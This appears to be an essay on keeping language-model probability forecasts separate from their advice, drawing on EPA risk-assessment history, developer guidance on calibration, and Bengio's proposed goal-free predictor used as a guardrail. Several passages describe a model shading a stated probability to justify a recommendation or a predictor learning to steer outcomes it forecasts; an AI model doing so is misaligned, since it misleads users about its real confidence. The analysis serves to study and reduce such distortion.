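By 2008, many risk assessments at the Environmental Protection Agency were taking 10 to 20 years. The agency had been working since the 1980s on trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant linked to cancer, and did not expect to finish until 2010. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) notes that state and federal agencies went on making decisions without the completed assessments, and nobody knew whether those decisions protected people's health.

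The committee partly blamed a misreading of the 1983 report. People had taken the conceptual distinction to mean that assessors should be shielded from the decision their work was supposed to inform. Assessors who don't know the decision can't tell how much detail it needs or when to stop, and they may answer the wrong question.

The treatment example shows how a forecast can be accurate but predict the wrong event. Suppose half of the people with the illness recover without treatment and come to no harm. A forecaster who knows nothing about the decision correctly puts the chance of illness at 0.3. But the chance that this patient is ill and needs treatment is 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so the right advice is not to treat.

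The committee proposed changing the order of work. Regulators would first list their options, including doing nothing. Assessors would then estimate the risk under each option, and regulators would choose only after that. Assessment would remain separate from management, and the regulators' preferences were not to influence the estimates.

The evidence that shielding assessors caused the delays is weak. The committee listed scientific controversy, uncertain data, legal requirements, politics and economics among the causes, and it did not compare agencies that shielded their assessors with agencies that didn't. Its narrower point, that a forecaster has to know which facts the decision depends on, is hard to dispute.

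That point applies to language models too, but Yamin and colleagues found that telling models how bad each error would be can shift the probabilities they state. A model asked for a forecast should therefore be told what the options are, but not how bad each error would be or which option anyone prefers.

### Developers' written guidance

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. As part of honesty, Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, which includes admitting uncertainty and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. As part of helpfulness, it wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation and isn't watered down by defensive caution. Claude should also avoid motivated reasoning and examine convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones. A probability that supports the advice Claude has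 just given is a convenient conclusion, so this principle comes close to addressing the problem of advice distorting forecasts.

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec*. The 2025 versions tell models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, particularly when the stakes are high. They rank confident answers above hedged ones when the answer is right, and below them when it is wrong. They also warn against flattering users and say that the factual content of a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

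Neither document has a rule about how a probability should relate to a recommendation in the same reply, but one can derive such a rule from either. If a model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of illness when asked for a forecast and the same patient a 0.6 chance when asked for advice, having learned nothing in between, at least one of those numbers doesn't match its actual confidence.

But a principle that a model has to derive for itself may have little effect. When Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer, it made almost no difference, and Seo and colleagues barely improved Gemma's calibration by telling it to consider its own answer. Developers can also train a model on their guidance, which may work better than prompting alone, but the training examples would need to contain both a forecast and advice.

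OpenAI's rule of thumb could also work badly for the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness. Any probability above 0.2 leads to the same advice, so a model that applies the rule narrowly might leave the number out. A second reader with a threshold of 0.5 would then see a recommendation to have the treatment and nothing to suggest it was wrong for them.

Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A model that only made forecasts might reasonably be another exception, since guidance on how to advise people wouldn't apply to it.

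### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing any goals of its own. They mainly want to avoid building powerful systems whose goals conflict with people's, but a predictor that isn't trying to influence what people do would also have less reason to distort its probabilities.

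The system has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that the data make more probable. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.25 and implies a 0.9 chance that the patient is ill, while another has a probability of 0.75 and implies a 0.1 chance. The system's estimate of the chance of illness is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The calculation does not involve what anyone should do about the illness.

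The predictor would also treat what people write as evidence to be explained, rather than assuming it is true. If a patient's records include a doctor's note recommending treatment, an ordinary language model might raise its estimate of illness to match the note. A system that modeled the doctor's reasons for writing the note would account for the doctor's threshold. A doctor who recommends treatment whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2 would recommend it to a patient at 0.25 as readily as to one at 0.9, so the note is only modest evidence of illness.

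In theory, the data and the starting assumptions determine a single correct probability, so a system that computed it would have no freedom to favour one outcome. A real system could only approximate the calculation, because there are too many possible theories to consider, and its errors might still favour one action. It would also have to learn from data that its own forecasts hadn't influenced. If developers rewarded it for accuracy on events that clients changed by acting on its forecasts, it would again have an incentive to steer those events.

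Somebody also has to turn the prediction into a decision. One use Bengio and colleagues suggest for the predictor is as a guardrail on another AI system. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if that chance was above a limit. As in Jeffrey's division of labour, the predictor would supply the probability and people would choose the threshold. But the proposal is a research plan, and it doesn't show that a trained predictor would give more honest probabilities than an ordinary language model asked only for a forecast.

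### Four ways to arrange it

Developers and users have simpler options. This table applies four of them to the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness.

| Arrangement | What happens | What could still distort the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Probability first, same reply | The model writes "30%", then recommends treatment | The model may have settled on treatment before it wrote the number |
| Separate contexts | One conversation produces "30%" and another the recommendation | The model may lean towards treatment before anyone asks for advice |
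| Separate forecasting model | A model that never gives advice says "30%", and an assistant recommends treatment | Its training may have rewarded forecasts that steer the decision |
| Stated threshold | The patient chooses a threshold of 20%, and 30% is above it, so the advice is to treat | The model may shade the number to get it over the threshold |

Asking for the probability first is the easiest method to implement, and it stops the written recommendation from influencing the number. But any reasoning that comes before both can still influence it. A model that has already written several paragraphs on why the patient should have treatment has produced the one-sided text that the debate experiments suggest is a problem. Training the answer and the confidence with separate signals has the same limitation, because the model still produces both in one context.

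Asking for the forecast in a separate context removes the recommendation and the reasons for it from the model's input. Presenting the recommendation as the user's would change only who seems to have made it. A separate context can't remove a bias that the model has in every conversation, such as a general tendency to overstate medical risks.

A separate forecasting model might avoid some of these biases. Its developers could train it on outcomes with a proper scoring rule and never on people's ratings of its advice, so it wouldn't learn to sound confident to please raters. The developers would have to pay for a second model and keep it about as knowledgeable as the assistant. Otherwise the assistant might have good reason to disagree with the forecast, and the user wouldn't know which to believe.

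Stating a threshold lets anyone check the advice with a simple calculation. A patient who knows no decision theory can set the threshold by saying how many needless courses of treatment would be as bad as one missed illness. An answer of four gives a threshold of 0.2. Software can then compare the forecast probability with the threshold, which avoids the errors Yamin and colleagues found when they told models which costs to use.

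But a threshold could also put more pressure on the probability. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 18% but still leans towards treatment. If its recommendation is unrestricted, it can report 18% and advise treatment anyway, which is inconsistent but doesn't distort the probability. If the advice has to follow from the probability, the model can recommend treatment only by raising the reported figure a few points, to above 20%.

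The obvious fix is to combine a stated threshold with separate contexts, which works much better than a threshold alone. A model that estimates the risk in a conversation that doesn't mention the threshold can't adjust its estimate to fall on a particular side of it. The patient should also choose the threshold before seeing the probability, because otherwise the patient or the model could pick one that justifies a decision already made.

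### When the forecast and the advice disagree

Separate conversations can produce contradictory replies. Suppose patients read that their risk is 30% and that anything over 20% calls for treatment. Suppose also that the estimate the model forms while giving advice varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the variation that Yamin and colleagues found in stated probabilities. If the variation follows a bell curve, the estimate will fall below 20% about 16% of the time, and roughly one patient in six will also read that they shouldn't have the treatment.

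Passing the probability to the advice conversation would prevent most of these contradictions, and information would flow only from the forecast to the advice. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5 its own earlier estimate, with reasoning set to high, all its decisions followed a single rule.

Leaving some contradictions between the forecast and the advice visible may be useful, though. They are most common when the probability is close to the threshold, and the patient should know when a decision is close. A model that writes both in one reply can remove a contradiction by changing the probability, without the reader learning that there was one.

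### What the adviser learns too late

If the forecast is fixed before the model starts on the advice, it can't reflect anything the model finds while working out what to recommend. Losing that information can do more harm than distortion does. In the earlier example, 100 patients all seem to have a 0.3 chance of illness until the model rereads the records and puts half of them at 0.1 and half at 0.5. A forecast fixed before that rereading would leave them all at 0.3.

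If the advice has to follow from the original forecast, all 100 patients are treated, and the expected loss is 0.7 each. With the new estimates, the patients at 0.1 go untreated, with an expected loss of 0.4, and those at 0.5 are treated, with an expected loss of 0.5, for an average of 0.45. Ignoring the new estimates therefore raises each patient's expected loss by 0.25 on average, whereas overstating the risk as 0.6 would not have raised it.

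A sensible compromise is to send the new evidence to a fresh forecasting conversation without the recommendation. For example, the model should pass on an abnormal test result but not the conclusion that the patient needs treatment. A model that already favours treatment may still pass on mainly the findings that support it, as the travel agents in Jonas and Frey's study did. Asking for findings on both sides, or having the model in the forecasting conversation reread the full records with the new question in mind, would reduce this risk.

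### People who want to know what to do

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that everyone who receives a probability can judge how bad each outcome would be and work out what to do. Many people can't, or don't want to. A patient who hears only an honest forecast of a 30% chance of illness may reasonably think "I'm probably fine" and go without treatment. The expected loss is then 1.2, compared with 0.7 for a patient who gets good advice without a number and follows it.

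An assistant doesn't have to show the probability and the recommendation in the order it produces them. Software can get the probability first, in a separate conversation, then apply the threshold and show the patient the recommendation, with the probability and the threshold underneath. Patients who only want to know what to do can stop after the first line. Patients who mind needless treatment more than a 20% threshold reflects can see that the advice depends on that threshold and that their own is higher.

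### The estimate behind the advice

Advice depends on a probability estimate whether or not the model states it, so leaving the estimate out doesn't avoid distortion. If a model recommends treatment using a threshold of 0.2, it is acting as though the risk is above 0.2. Rudner's point has some force here, since anyone who gives advice under uncertainty has in effect settled on a probability, or at least a range.

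Separate contexts can make this estimate harder to see. The patient reads a probability of 0.3 in the forecasting conversation, while the conversation that produced the advice may have relied on 0.5. Both figures are above the patient's threshold of 0.2, so the advice is the same and the patient has no reason to suspect a mismatch. If the patient later decides that needless treatment is worse than they thought and raises their threshold to 0.4, advice based on 0.5 will still favour treatment, even though the forecast they read is now too low to justify it.

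A tester can find the hidden estimate by changing the threshold and watching when the advice changes, much as Smolin and Wilder inferred models' beliefs from their decisions. If a model recommends treatment at every threshold up to 45% and advises against it from 50%, it is acting on a risk between those two figures, whatever number it gave before. If that risk differs from the stated 30%, the patient would know that the advice doesn't rest on the published forecast, though the gap alone wouldn't show distortion.
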